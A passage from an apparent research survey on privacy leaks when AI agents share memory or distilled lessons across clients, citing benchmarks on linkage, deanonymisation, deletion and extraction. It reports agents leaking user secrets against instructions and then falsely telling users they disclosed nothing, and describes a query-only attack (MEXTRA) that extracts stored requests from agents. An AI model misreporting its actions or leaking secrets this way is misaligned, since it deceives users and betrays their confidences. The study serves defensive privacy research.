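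Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* that ordinary code should enforce such limits. A language model reads trusted instructions and an attacker's text in the same stream, so an attacker can write text that the model may mistake for an instruction. A second model used to check the first reads the same text and can make the same mistake.

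In one of Bhattarai and Vu's examples, information leaks without an attacker. An agent helps a research group with crystallography, the study of how atoms are arranged in crystals. It learns one scientist's preferred methods and settings and saves them in a playbook the whole group can use. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished project. The methods and settings probably looked like good general advice, which is what a playbook should contain. Code can enforce a label that restricts them to one scientist, but somebody has to apply the label first. Labelling by origin would work here, because the entry came from that scientist's experiments. Bhattarai and Vu say that boundaries of this kind are necessary but not enough to make agents safe.

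Labels also tend to spread too far. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet tell precisely which inputs influenced a model's output, so a careful system must give the output the labels of every input. If the packager's agent finds a bug in a public spreadsheet library while working on the takeover, its note about the bug becomes confidential too, and somebody has to release it by hand. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes this arrangement, in which memory is private by default and leaves only through an explicit step, such as an export that a person approves.

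### Contextual integrity and the PiSAs experiments

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives this view a wider basis. On her account, whether it is right to pass on information depends on the norms of the setting in which someone first shared it. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it and whom it concerns. An employee may properly tell the personnel department about a medical appointment, but the department shouldn't mention it to a colleague who wants to arrange a meeting. Similarly, the packager's own agent may properly read its supply contracts, but a lesson that passes what the agent learned from them to a competitor moves that information into a setting with different norms.

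The theory doesn't require consent every time, because the norms may already allow a transfer. Patients, for example, expect one doctor to consult another. Businesses have had little time to develop shared expectations about agents that learn from one client and then work for another. Until they do, asking the client is a cautious choice.

In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respect such norms when several colleagues share one system. Their benchmark has 265 invented workplace scenarios, such as assigning work or planning a patient's discharge from hospital. For each fact, the researchers recorded who may see it and whether the task needs it. Every task has a correct solution that reveals nothing improper.

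In one set of runs, Gupta and colleagues compared four kinds of memory. Each person had an agent, and a coordinator passed messages between the agents. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6-Sol, with strict instructions to protect privacy. The last column gives the share of facts that should have stayed hidden from a person but reached that person's agent, or a store the agent could read, in at least one of three runs.

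| Memory | Messages per run | Needed facts found | Hidden facts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 11.0% |
| Private stores only | 12.3 | 54.3% | 10.1% |
| Shared store only | 5.7 | 66.4% | 34.8% |
| Private and shared stores | 6.1 | 65.5% | 36.5% |

Sharing made the agents more efficient. With both kinds of store, they sent about half as many messages and found more of the facts they needed. But exposure of hidden facts rose from 11.0% to 36.5%, and almost all of it came from the shared store (35.8%).

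Even with strict instructions and private stores for confidential facts, the agents exposed about as much in the shared store as they did when it was the only store (34.1%). This is good evidence against letting a model decide what to share, but weaker evidence about lessons, because the scenarios involved specific facts about colleagues and nobody asked the agents to turn them into general advice.

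Other results from the benchmark suggest that lessons would have the same problem. When a single agent handled everything, it almost never passed on personal details unrelated to the task (0.2%). But it passed on 35.7% of private details attached to a fact it needed, and 42.9% of facts that looked relevant but shouldn't have affected the decision. A model that writes lessons also selects what seems relevant, so it might include details of a client's takeover in advice about takeovers.

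People don't always agree about who should see a fact. Human reviewers matched the benchmark's labels on this question in 80.6% of cases. Such disputes can arise under a rule based on the norms of a setting. Requiring the client's agreement settles them because the client decides.

### Objections

A platform that waits for clients' permission to share lessons gives up some of the gains from strangers' work that the experiments on shared stores found. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual choice as one between sharing everything, which leaks private information, and keeping every store separate, which prevents agents from sharing knowledge. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several people, found a consistent tension among usefulness, control over access and the ability to forget.

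Supporters can answer that some of the sharing that separation prevents is harmful. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that served more than one user. One user gave the agent a harmless local instruction, such as to read "last year" as the past 12 months, and the agent later applied it to other users who meant the calendar year. Such instructions changed the results in 57% to 71% of runs, though the rate in ordinary use would be lower because the researchers picked later tasks that the instruction was likely to affect. Cleaning the records before storage cut the rate from 57% to 6% in a workplace chat system, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases. These results support keeping local habits separate, but they don't help a client who would have benefited from another client's warning about a real fault.

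Asking for permission also takes time. A columnist for the State Bar of Wisconsin describes how a lawyer can get a client's permission to post the client's unusual problem to a discussion list. The lawyer tells the client that the post would include no names and that readers are unlikely to recognize the client, and explains the risks and alternatives. This is easy for one question, but if an agent proposed five lessons every night, a manager would soon approve them without reading them. A client could instead give standing permission for one category, such as bugs in public software, and decide individually about lessons that concern its own business. Somebody must then sort the lessons into categories, and if a model does the sorting, it will make mistakes like AIM's.

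It is also unclear how much clients can understand when they agree. The American Bar Association lets lawyers seek consent in advance but warns that they may be unable to explain the risk until they have an actual message to show. In Opinion 512, it says that standard contract wording is not enough and that fully informed consent to self-learning tools will be hard to obtain. A guide from the Illinois ARDC, the state's regulator of lawyers, quotes the opinion and says that clients must be told, among other things, how others might use the information against them. The ARDC also accepts that offering a choice may sometimes be infeasible, and recommends other safeguards in those cases.

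A platform can show the client the exact lesson instead of giving only a general warning. But the client also needs to know who will read the lesson and what those readers already know. Telling the packager that four other packagers use the platform would help it judge the risk, but would also reveal something about those four. If the lesson came from the law firm's agent, the firm's approval would not count as the packager's. Consent is also hard to reverse because, as Lin and colleagues point out, anything derived from a deleted source has to be withdrawn separately.

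Finally, a client could refuse to share and still read everyone else's lessons. Clients gain nothing directly from teaching others, so many might do this and leave the store nearly empty. A platform could let only contributors read the store, but a small company that depends on the lessons might then feel forced to share. Paying clients for each lesson would put less pressure on them, and judging by the market for skills, some would probably sell. The packager could then sell its advice about supply contracts after the takeover and keep the heating order to itself.

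## Does removing names and figures hide the source?

Removing names and figures from a lesson hides its source only if what remains could have come from many clients. Supporters of abstraction expect this to be true in most cases. The other three views start by doubting it, largely because of earlier attempts to publish records about people without their names.

### Linkage attacks on records without names

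In a linkage attack, someone matches records without names to a second source that has them. Sweeney matched Massachusetts medical records to a voter list using only date of birth, sex and postcode. The governor, William Weld, lived in Cambridge, and Sweeney bought the city's voter list for $20. Six voters on the list had Weld's date of birth, three of those were men, and only one of the three lived in his postcode.

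Sweeney later estimated from the 1990 census that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87% of Americans. The computer scientist Philippe Golle put the figure at 63%, using the 2000 census. The percentages are high because eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give about 58,000 combinations, while an American postcode had fewer than 10,000 residents on average. Many residents therefore have a combination to themselves, even though the individual details are ordinary.

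Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2008 that people's tastes can identify them too. Two years earlier, the film-rental company Netflix had published about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 subscribers, with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov found that someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, could find that person's record in 99% of cases, even if two of the ratings were wrong. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. An office colleague could learn that much from a few conversations about films.

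The researchers also compared the Netflix records with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. For two of these users, one Netflix record fitted far better than any other. Anyone who made these matches could also see films the two had rated on Netflix but never mentioned in public.

Rarity explains much of this, because a film that few people have rated rules out many more subscribers than a blockbuster that half of them have seen. The matching method gave more weight to rarely rated films, and it accepted a match only when the best record was well ahead of the second best. Even without dates, knowing six out of eight films was enough to single out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular.

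A client's work also mixes common and rare facts. Every company on the platform reads contracts and sends invoices, so a lesson about either doesn't reveal which client it came from, but the phrase "chip packager" immediately identifies one. Replacing it with "manufacturer" removes that clue, but weaker clues can still identify the client in combination. Suppose the lesson becomes "When a manufacturer that relies on single suppliers in Japan buys a rival near its March year-end, ask suppliers early to waive change-of-control clauses." If 12 of the 40 clients are manufacturers, four of those rely on single suppliers in Japan, and only one of the four closes its books in March, the lesson still identifies the packager.

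The small number of clients makes the source easier to identify. If each yes-or-no fact halves the number of candidates left, narrowing 480,000 subscribers to one takes about 19 facts, while narrowing 40 clients to one takes between five and six. But a company's suppliers are harder to find out than a person's birthday, and the recipient must have some reason to think the source is among the 40. Competitors and suppliers are the recipients most likely to know such facts and have such a reason.

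### What scrubbing leaves in a skill

SkillLadder, which Nan Chen and colleagues published in the *Findings* of the EMNLP 2026 conference, comes closest to testing attribution directly. It shares skills among simulated users after scrubbing entities (such as names) and lineage (traces of where a skill came from). According to Lin and colleagues, the highest level of scrubbing removed every entity it covered. Guesses about which user a skill came from were still right more often than chance.

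So a skill can pass a perfect check for names and still carry information about its source. How much this matters depends on the number of users and the success rate of the guesses, and Lin and colleagues give neither. With ten equally likely users, for example, random guesses would be right 10% of the time, so success rates of 12% and 90% would both be better than chance. The result shows that removing entities doesn't always hide the source, but it doesn't establish that a recipient could identify the source with any confidence.

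Even weak clues add up if a recipient knows that several lessons came from the same client. Suppose the packager is 1.5 times as likely as any other client to produce the wording of each lesson, and that the clues in different lessons are independent. With 40 equally likely clients, one lesson raises the probability that the packager is the source from 2.5% to 3.7%. Ten lessons raise it to about 60%, and 20 to about 99%. Real clues would overlap, so the probability would rise more slowly.

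A recipient might group lessons by shared vocabulary or by when they appeared. Lin and colleagues point out that FedSkillGit's server doesn't need to, because it sees who submitted each edit and when.

A skill can also preserve what its source is like. *When Agents Learn to Be You* tested this with 2,500 conversations between 50 invented people and an assistant. Models distilled each person's conversations into a "persona skill" that lets an agent respond as that person would. The researchers checked which of the person's attributes appeared in the skill, whether an agent using it revealed them when asked, and whether the agent picked up the person's vocabulary.

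Two defences were tested separately: removing private details from the conversations before distillation, and obscuring evidence of the person in the finished skill. Both mainly suppressed surface habits of communication, while deeper facts about background and personality stayed exposed. Such facts are hard to remove because distillation draws on many conversations at once. A model can infer someone's occupation from 50 questions even if none of them states it.

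A persona skill is meant to resemble someone, so it should reveal more about its source than advice on supply contracts does. Recovering a person's traits is also not enough to identify the person, because someone still has to match the traits to a name. But a distilled lesson may also reflect a client's size, industry and way of working, which are the facts a recipient would try to match to a name.

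Sanitisation can still reduce the risk. Lin and colleagues describe a simulation by Kaneko and colleagues in which anonymising an assistant's stored summaries reduced what a model could infer about the user from the accumulated record. Telling the assistant not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them also helped, and it kept the conversations more coherent.

### Counting the patients who fit

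In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used records from a hospital emergency department to measure how far a set of ordinary facts narrows down who a patient could be. In their system, the hospital's agent manages each case and can ask more capable models outside the hospital for advice. An attacker model reads everything the agent sent and picks out facts such as the patient's age, sex, vital signs and complaint. The researchers then count how many of the 205,504 patients in the full database fit all of those facts, and in one example only nine did.

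Each patient in the test had visited between three and ten times. To measure linkage between visits, the researchers counted how many people fitted the facts from all of a patient's visits. Adding a visit can never raise this number, and a patient may be the only person who fits all the facts even if those from any single visit fit many people.

When an agent without PrivMeSA's training consulted outside models, the researchers could narrow the patient to ten or fewer people in 74% of cases with one of the two local models tested. Once they linked visits, they could do so for at least 91% of patients. The result was also at least 91% for PAPILLON, an existing system that rewrites each request before it leaves the hospital to limit private information. Rewriting therefore protected very few patients from this attack, because the clinical facts that identified them were the ones the outside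 model needed.

PrivMeSA left no patient in that position. Its designers trained the agent with a reward that fell as fewer patients fitted the facts, counted over the whole consultation rather than message by message. They used different models as the attacker in training and in the final test, so the agent couldn't succeed just by exploiting the first attacker's weaknesses. It was also more accurate than the agent without this training, by 15.8 percentage points with one local model and 2.8 with the other. Hiding the source didn't have to make the advice less useful, provided the system measured how many people fitted the description.

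The attacker in this test could search the database that the patients came from, which few real attackers could do. A competitor with a platform's client list is in a somewhat similar position, because it can look up 40 companies in an afternoon. A platform could copy the method by keeping a table of its clients' industries, sizes, locations and recent deals, and counting how many clients fit each lesson.

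PrivMeSA also accumulates lessons across patients. After a consultation, a model turns the outside specialist's answer into a general rule, which is stored with a general question and a note of where it came from. The agent looks for a suitable rule before asking for help again, which reduced messages to the specialists by 15%. The lessons stay inside the hospital, and Wang and colleagues measured privacy only on messages that left it. If hospitals pooled their lessons, they would need to measure the privacy of the lessons too, because a rule about a rare combination of conditions might fit only one patient.

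### Clues that matter only together

The packager's three related lessons, on merger filings, short-term loans and suppliers' waivers, might each look harmless when its agent writes them. Yang, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, MemJoin, to study this problem in the memory of a single user's agent (*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, 2026). Each of its 288 invented cases hides a sensitive fact that nobody could work out from any one conversation.

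In one case, a conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a neighbourhood centre's repayment schedule for people behind on their rent. A second links the user's next payment to a sequence of payments, a third links that sequence to Wickerway Circuit, and a fourth gives the date. Together, the four conversations show that the user is in arrears, and when and where the next payment is due. The agent later has to write to a letting office about changing a payment date, which doesn't require mentioning the schedule.

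Models checked how each case was built. Three had to reject the secret when given any single conversation, and again when given all the conversations with one linking reference broken. At least two had to recover the secret from the intact history.

Yang and colleagues tested six memory systems, using the same model to write the answers each time. The model was told not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. They counted a case as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. Disclosures occurred in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received the full conversations instead.

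A further test compared two ways of cleaning the memories just before the model read them. It used A-Mem, the system with the highest disclosure rate, and 287 of the cases. Lin and colleagues give the results:

| Memories the model read | Secret disclosed | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.9% | 20.2% |
| Values masked | 0% | 5.2% |
| Linking clues removed | 5.6% | 19.2% |

Masking values stopped every disclosure but also cut the number of completed tasks by about three quarters. The model completed more tasks with no memories (12.8%) than with masked ones. The masked memories may have led it to leave gaps where it would otherwise have written something sensible.

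Removing the linking clues cut disclosures from 40 cases to 16 and lowered task completion by only one percentage point. Part of the drop in disclosures may have come from the model refusing all or part of the request more often, in 14.1% of answers, up from 7.2%. Completion was low throughout, so the comparison of usefulness rests on fewer than 60 successes in each condition.

MemJoin tests what an agent reveals about its own user, not whether a lesson can be traced to an unknown client. But the result suggests that a platform may be removing the wrong details. If the packager's three lessons all mention "a cross-border purchase closing in spring", deleting that phrase from each would probably protect the packager more than deleting the size of the loan. A filter that checks each lesson as it arrives would struggle to do this, because the phrase isn't repeated until the second lesson.

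### Language models make linkage cheaper

Narayanan and Shmatikov worked with structured tables of ratings. To link ordinary prose to its source, someone used to have to read it, notice the revealing details and search for them, which few people would do without a strong motive. Language models can now do much of this work.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested how well language models could link a person's accounts by what they had written. In the most successful test, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. At the same 90% rate, the best method without a language model found almost none of the true matches. An agent with access to the web also identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from pseudonymous profiles.

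The same agent identified some participants in interviews published by Anthropic. In December 2025, the company released 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In January 2026, the computer scientist Tianshi Li reported that widely available models with web search had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work. The links revealed who had written that work and, in some cases, exactly who the interviewee was.

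These rates don't apply directly to shared lessons. An interview or a history of forum posts contains far more clues than a few lines of advice, and scientists publish detailed accounts of their work under their own names. But companies also leave public traces, such as patents, job advertisements and annual reports, and a platform has far fewer clients than the web has users.

An agent that receives a lesson will often be able to search the web. Its owner may ask where a piece of advice came from before relying on it, without any interest in exposing anyone.

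### The European test of identifiability

European data protection law applies a similar test to information about people. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, information is anonymous if nobody can identify the person it concerns by "means reasonably likely to be used". Courts consider the cost and time that identification would take and the technology available. Unchanged information can therefore stop being anonymous as it becomes easier to link to other data.

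The regulation protects living people, not companies. It could apply to a lesson that points to one of the packager's engineers, but it doesn't protect the packager's takeover plans as such. Its test is still useful for a platform because it depends on what someone could realistically find out, not on whether the text contains a name.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified whose knowledge counts. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which couldn't look up the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the Board should have told the commenters that Deloitte might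 receive their data.

The court held that coded data of this kind is not automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which could still connect them to their authors. For Deloitte, the answer depended on whether it could reasonably identify the authors, including by combining the comments with other information. Even if Deloitte could not, the Board had to tell the authors who the recipients of their data would be, because that duty arose when the Board collected the comments and depended on whether the Board itself could identify the authors.

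By the same reasoning, a lesson that describes one of the packager's engineers might be anonymous to a hospital group, but not to a rival packager that knows the engineer or to an operator that knows which client submitted the lesson. Labelling the whole store "anonymised" therefore doesn't make every lesson anonymous to everyone who holds it. Even if recipients can't identify the people described, the platform still has to tell those people at the start where information about them may go.

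The law may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing into the regulation that information isn't personal data for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person it relates to. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers not to adopt the change, arguing that it went well beyond a technical amendment.

### Testing with a realistic recipient

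Most checks on shared lessons, including the FederatedSkill audit, look for sensitive details in the text. A better test would give the lessons to an adversary who knows what a real recipient knows, and measure how often the adversary names the right client.

For the takeover example, the adversary could be a capable agent with web search, the platform's client list and what a rival packager would ordinarily know. It should see the whole store, including the date each lesson appeared, because some clues may be revealing only when lessons are read together. For each lesson, it would assign a probability to every client and to the lesson having come from someone else, such as a law firm working for the client. The testers should repeat the exercise with an adversary that has a supplier's knowledge, since a supplier may recognise contract terms that a rival wouldn't.

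Chance is too low a baseline for this test. If newspapers already report that the packager is looking for a rival to buy, an adversary might guess correctly without reading any lessons. So the testers should also ask the adversary what it believes about the packager after seeing a store built without the packager's work. Asking about the packager directly would also catch an adversary that attributes a lesson to the law firm but still works out that the packager is planning a takeover.

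An adversary's average success rate can hide serious exposure of individual clients. Suppose an adversary always recognises lessons from two unusual clients and guesses at random among all 40 clients for the rest. If each client contributes the same number of lessons, the adversary is right only about 7% of the time, yet the two unusual clients have no protection. The platform should report the results for each client. It should also report how often the adversary is right when it is confident, because a recipient can ignore the lessons it can't attribute to a client and act on the few it can.

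No test can anticipate everything that recipients will later learn. Once the packager announces that it has bought Delmar, a competitor could return to lessons written during those months and recognise which ones describe still-secret details, such as the packager's weak supply contracts or its difficulty borrowing money.

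## How much of the source do agents' memories keep?

Two of the four views depend on how much of a client's work stays in the written memory that agents read. Supporters of abstraction expect distillation to discard the private details, and supporters of consent expect that a client who changes its mind can withdraw the lessons drawn from its work.

Researchers have tested these expectations mostly on stored conversations, either raw or summarized. *When Agents Learn to Be You* comes closest to testing lessons, but it studies skills that imitate particular people. Personal traits reached the finished skills with all three models and all three distillation methods in its benchmark, which suggests that distillation itself causes the leak, rather than one careless design. But a skill meant to imitate someone probably reveals more about its source than an ordinary lesson does.

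Research on memorisation began with model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Attackers have extracted training examples from language models by prompting them. Weights retain such text only as a by-product of training, whereas designers build an agent's memory to retain text, and it can return that text word for word. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, treat this as a separate form of memorisation. A written store is easier to inspect and correct than weights, but if a platform also trains a model on its lessons, deleting them from the store does not change the weights. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore defines forgetting across every route by which an agent could recover a fact: its weights, its memory and anything derived from that memory, and its tools.

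### Recovering stored text

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes MEXTRA, an attack that gets an agent to reveal what earlier users asked it. The attacker has no access to the memory and can only send the agent requests. The researchers tested MEXTRA on EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patients' health records, and RAP, which shops on a simulated website. Each agent's memory held 200 earlier requests and the agent's solutions to them. For each new task, EHRAgent retrieved the four most similar entries and RAP retrieved the top three.

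With 30 attacking requests, MEXTRA recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. The agents had looked up only 55 and 27 different records, respectively, so nearly everything that entered an agent's prompt also reached the attacker. The attacker's main difficulty was getting the agent to look up different records each time.

The way an agent matched tasks to records made a large difference to how many requests the attack recovered. EHRAgent used edit distance, which counts the character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers made it compare meanings instead, the number fell from 50 to 20. Switching RAP from comparing meanings to edit distance raised its number from 26 to 46. The attack also recovered more requests when the agent looked up more records per task or had a larger memory, although it recovered a smaller share of a larger memory.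 It recovered 31 requests from EHRAgent with a memory of 50 records, and 59 with a memory of 500.

Both agents stored raw requests and kept all users' records together. The researchers point out that separate memories for each user would limit the attack. That defence doesn't suit a shared store of lessons, which exists so that clients' agents can read one another's lessons. The lessons are less sensitive than raw requests, and recipients may be allowed to read them anyway. The greater risk is in the other information stored with them. MIXUA, for example, stores a note of where each lesson came from, and its privacy probes searched the stored text without questioning an agent about it. If such notes enter the prompt along with the lessons, a MEXTRA-style attack might return them too.

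A competitor could also use the attack to collect lessons in bulk. An agent that looks up three lessons for each task normally shows its user only a small part of the store, but someone who collects a few dozen lessons is much more likely to find several from the same client.

### What summarising removes

Chen and colleagues measured how much storing summaries reduces this exposure. They took 500 chat histories from a public benchmark and planted made-up codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in the users' messages. The memory stored either the full messages, the key personal facts from each session, or one sentence per session. The extraction rate is the share of codes that the agent repeated exactly when an attacker questioned it. Personalisation recall is the share of questions about the user that the agent answered correctly.

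| What the memory stored | Codes extracted (Gemma 3 12B) | Recall (Gemma 3 12B) | Codes extracted (GPT-4o-mini) | Recall (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Storing summaries of key facts instead of full messages reduced extraction by about 60% and recall by about five percentage points. On a stricter measure, which checked individual facts in the answers, recall fell by two points or less. With full messages, looking up six stored items instead of one raised Gemma's recall from 46% to 66%, but it also raised extraction from 47% to 90%. With summaries, looking up more items hardly affected extraction in the main tests.

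This only partly supports the first view, because a random code is about the easiest kind of secret to lose. None of the questions depended on the codes, so a model picking out key facts was likely to drop them. The planted secrets in the FederatedSkill audit had the same weakness. Chen and colleagues also compared facts that can be paraphrased with facts that need exact wording. With Gemma, one-sentence summaries lowered recall of the exact-wording facts from 40% to 32%, but recall of the others only from 44% to 43%.

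Summarising therefore removed exact strings but mostly kept the meaning. An agent can word the packager's plan to buy a rival, or the order of its heating steps, in many ways. Models have stricter instructions to leave out particulars when writing lessons than when writing summaries, so lessons should contain even fewer codes and account numbers. But the experiment gives no reason to expect lessons to lose facts like the packager's, and its extraction rate, which counts only exact copies, would not detect those facts if they were reworded.

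### Deleting the source

Summaries can also keep information that has been deleted from the records they came from. Chen and colleagues measured how often a code could still be extracted after a request to forget it, testing raw records and summaries separately. Their forgetting residue score is the higher of the two rates. With Gemma and key-fact summaries, the score was 21% with no deletion and still 21% after the system removed the code from the raw record. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 22%. Most summaries had never contained the code, but deleting it from the raw record left it in those that had. The score fell to zero when the system rewrote the affected summary from the cleaned record, deleted the summary, or blanked out the code in it. These deletion tests used only 50 histories.

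*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) used a design very close to the comparison with and without the client's work. For each of 200 invented user profiles, one agent received a secret code in a message that the system later deleted, while a matched agent never received the code. An auditor that could only ask questions then tried to recover the code. It succeeded for 73.5% of the profiles, and a single direct question was enough for 68%. It never recovered a code from an agent that hadn't received one.

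The codes survived in summaries that the system had written before the deletion. When the system instead retired every summary that drew on the deleted message and rebuilt it from the remaining messages, the auditor recovered nothing. But these summaries were the original messages joined end to end, so the 73.5% can't be used to estimate how often a distilled lesson would retain a secret. The result that carries over better is that deleting a source doesn't change the text derived from it unless the system also removes or rebuilds that text.

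Saleh and colleagues also tested whether models could recover a code when no full copy survived. They stored its parts in separate records, with a public rule for joining them, and three models reconstructed the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases. A filter that stopped anyone from writing a deleted code back into memory did not change the 73.5% figure, because it checked only new entries.

Their work also shows that an audit can wrongly report success. Two of the models seemed to disclose nothing under one scoring method, but their full replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, in places that the scoring program didn't count.

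Other work on personal memory suggests the same. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested six memory systems on requests to forget and found that almost none of the requests passed all its checks, although the systems remembered reliably. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a claim in a user's profile may stay active after the conversation that supported it is gone. According to the survey, it is an open question how reliably systems can carry a deletion through to everything derived from the source.

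### Withdrawing a lesson with several sources

To withdraw the packager's lessons, a platform needs a complete record of which lessons came from which work. A lesson from one trajectory can become part of a skill that another client's agent follows, and a model can then distill a new lesson from that agent's trajectory. So the platform has to record what each agent read as well as what it wrote. Lin and colleagues report an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which a guard stopped an agent from retrieving a revoked company policy, but the policy could still influence decisions through records that the agent had derived from it earlier.

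Missing links in a recorded history hide more of a source's descendants when they are clustered together. Lin and colleagues deleted half of the links in some histories and then searched for a source's descendants. The search missed 36.9% of the descendants when the deleted links were scattered at random and 79.0% when they formed continuous stretches, as might happen if logging failed for a month.

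With a complete record, following every link may delete far too much. In eight test memories, the material connected to one source ranged from 5 of 96 records to the entire store. In a separate test with 24 memories, deleting everything connected to the secret removed the secret but also all the unrelated information the researchers checked for. Memories rebuilt from scratch without the secret kept the unrelated information in 22 of the 24 cases.

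Merged lessons are especially hard to handle when a client withdraws. Suppose the lesson about change-of-control clauses came from the packager, the retailer and the hospital group, and the packager withdraws. Deleting the lesson would take it from two clients who still agree to share it. Editing out the packager's part is unreliable once a model has blended three accounts into one sentence. The platform could rebuild the lesson from the other two clients' trajectories, but only if it has kept those trajectories, which are far more sensitive than the lesson.

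When a source is withdrawn, existing systems mostly remove what came from it. Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, described in a survey by Lin and colleagues, deletes items that came only from the withdrawn source and marks items with several sources as invalid. Zep Agent Skills, also in the survey, takes skills out of search when a source they depend on is deleted.

Rebuilding the lesson fits the with-and-without test best, because the new version draws only on the other two clients' work. But on a platform that requires three clients to support a lesson, this one would have only two and would have to be removed.

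Withdrawal can expose a client. If a phrase about chip packaging disappears from the store the day after the packager leaves, anyone who saved the previous version can guess whose phrase it was. Lin and colleagues similarly report that comparing versions of a trained model from before and after a deletion made it easier to tell whether a particular record had been in the training data. A platform could make this connection harder to draw by applying withdrawals in batches along with its ordinary updates.

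The record of sources is a risk too, because anyone who obtained a table linking every lesson to the clients behind it could easily identify those clients. If the platform keeps good records, a client that consents to sharing can later stop further use of its lessons there, but it can't delete the copies that competitors have already saved on their own systems or undo what they have learned from them.

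### Secrets that other records still reveal

Following links from a deleted record also fails when other records reveal the same secret independently. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets into invented conversations, each spanning about one to three months. For each secret, some messages stated it outright and about eight others supported it without stating it. In one case, a user asks the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. Other messages still connect the company to the firm, the firm to its owner, the owner to her husband, and her husband to his job.

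Zhang and colleagues deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them, and gave the agent's own model all the surviving records relevant to the secret. Across five memory designs and four models, the models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. When the agents had to search for the records themselves, they answered correctly only 17% to 77% of the time. A client that questions the agent to check whether a withdrawn secret is gone could therefore conclude that it is, even though the remaining records still reveal it.

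After a model deleted ten more messages, chosen from 20 that the memory's search had found, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Deleting the right three messages would have been enough on average. The search tended to return messages worded like the request to forget, so it could miss a revealing message about a dinner with someone's husband when the request was about hiring a firm. When the model chose its ten deletions from 60 messages instead of 20, recovery fell by a further 12.5 to 23.9 percentage points in the subset tested.

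MemCut's memories held conversations, raw or summarised, and the test gave the model the relevant records, which a real recipient would have to find. For lessons, the result matters most when a client withdraws only some of them. The packager might withdraw its lesson on suppliers' waivers but leave the ones on merger filings and short-term loans, which together could still point to a takeover. Withdrawing all the packager's lessons is safer. It is also simpler, because the platform needs to know only who supplied each lesson and doesn't have to judge what each one reveals. Lessons from the packager's law firm and bank would remain, since those came from other clients.

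### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent can also disclose what is in its memory without repeating any of it. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had agents do two tasks in a row on invented websites. On the first site, the agent read something private about its user, such as the user's trade union. The second site let users register through one of several organisations, including that union, or through a general option that worked just as well. The user had told the agent not to give personal details to any website.

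Agents chose the option that matched the secret in 61.1% of 7,630 sessions. They chose the same option only 1.2% of the time when the secret was different, so the first site influenced the choice. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes, before it reached the second site, that it would not share what it had learned. It leaked the secret in 56.7% of these sessions, compared with about 62% of the others. Strict privacy instructions also failed to keep hidden facts out of the shared store in the PiSAs experiments.

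The agents' own reports were no more reliable. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent later told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. A platform that asked its agents whether they had leaked a client's information would get many false denials.

Agents seldom revealed which bank or health provider a user had, but they much more often revealed facts such as the user's occupation or which item on a list the user was confidentially assigned to. They also wrote secrets into their notes in about a quarter of the sessions where the first task didn't require the secret, and once a secret was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time. Distilled lessons may also leak secrets, because a model writing them would read those notes as part of the trajectory.

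AgentTell used simple websites and tested facts that an agent had picked up earlier in the same session, not lessons from a shared store. But an agent that retrieves a lesson has it in the prompt in much the same way. The reconstructed skills in *Agent Skills Matter* are further evidence that an agent's actions can reveal the instructions behind them. For example, if a rival's agent used the lesson on heating steps to program an oven through the manufacturer's website, the manufacturer would learn the order of the steps without ever having used the platform.

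One possible defence compares the choice an agent makes with private information to the choice it would make without it. Lin and colleagues describe a gate that does this and withholds the agent's output as the differences build up over repeated requests. The gate reduced how much an observer could infer, but some information still leaked and the agent did worse on its tasks.

Refusing to share lessons doesn't remove this problem. The packager's own agent might visit a supplier's website with a question about a contract and pick the change-of-ownership form instead of the general enquiries form. The supplier could guess from that choice that a takeover was coming.

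## Does a minimum number of clients protect each of them?

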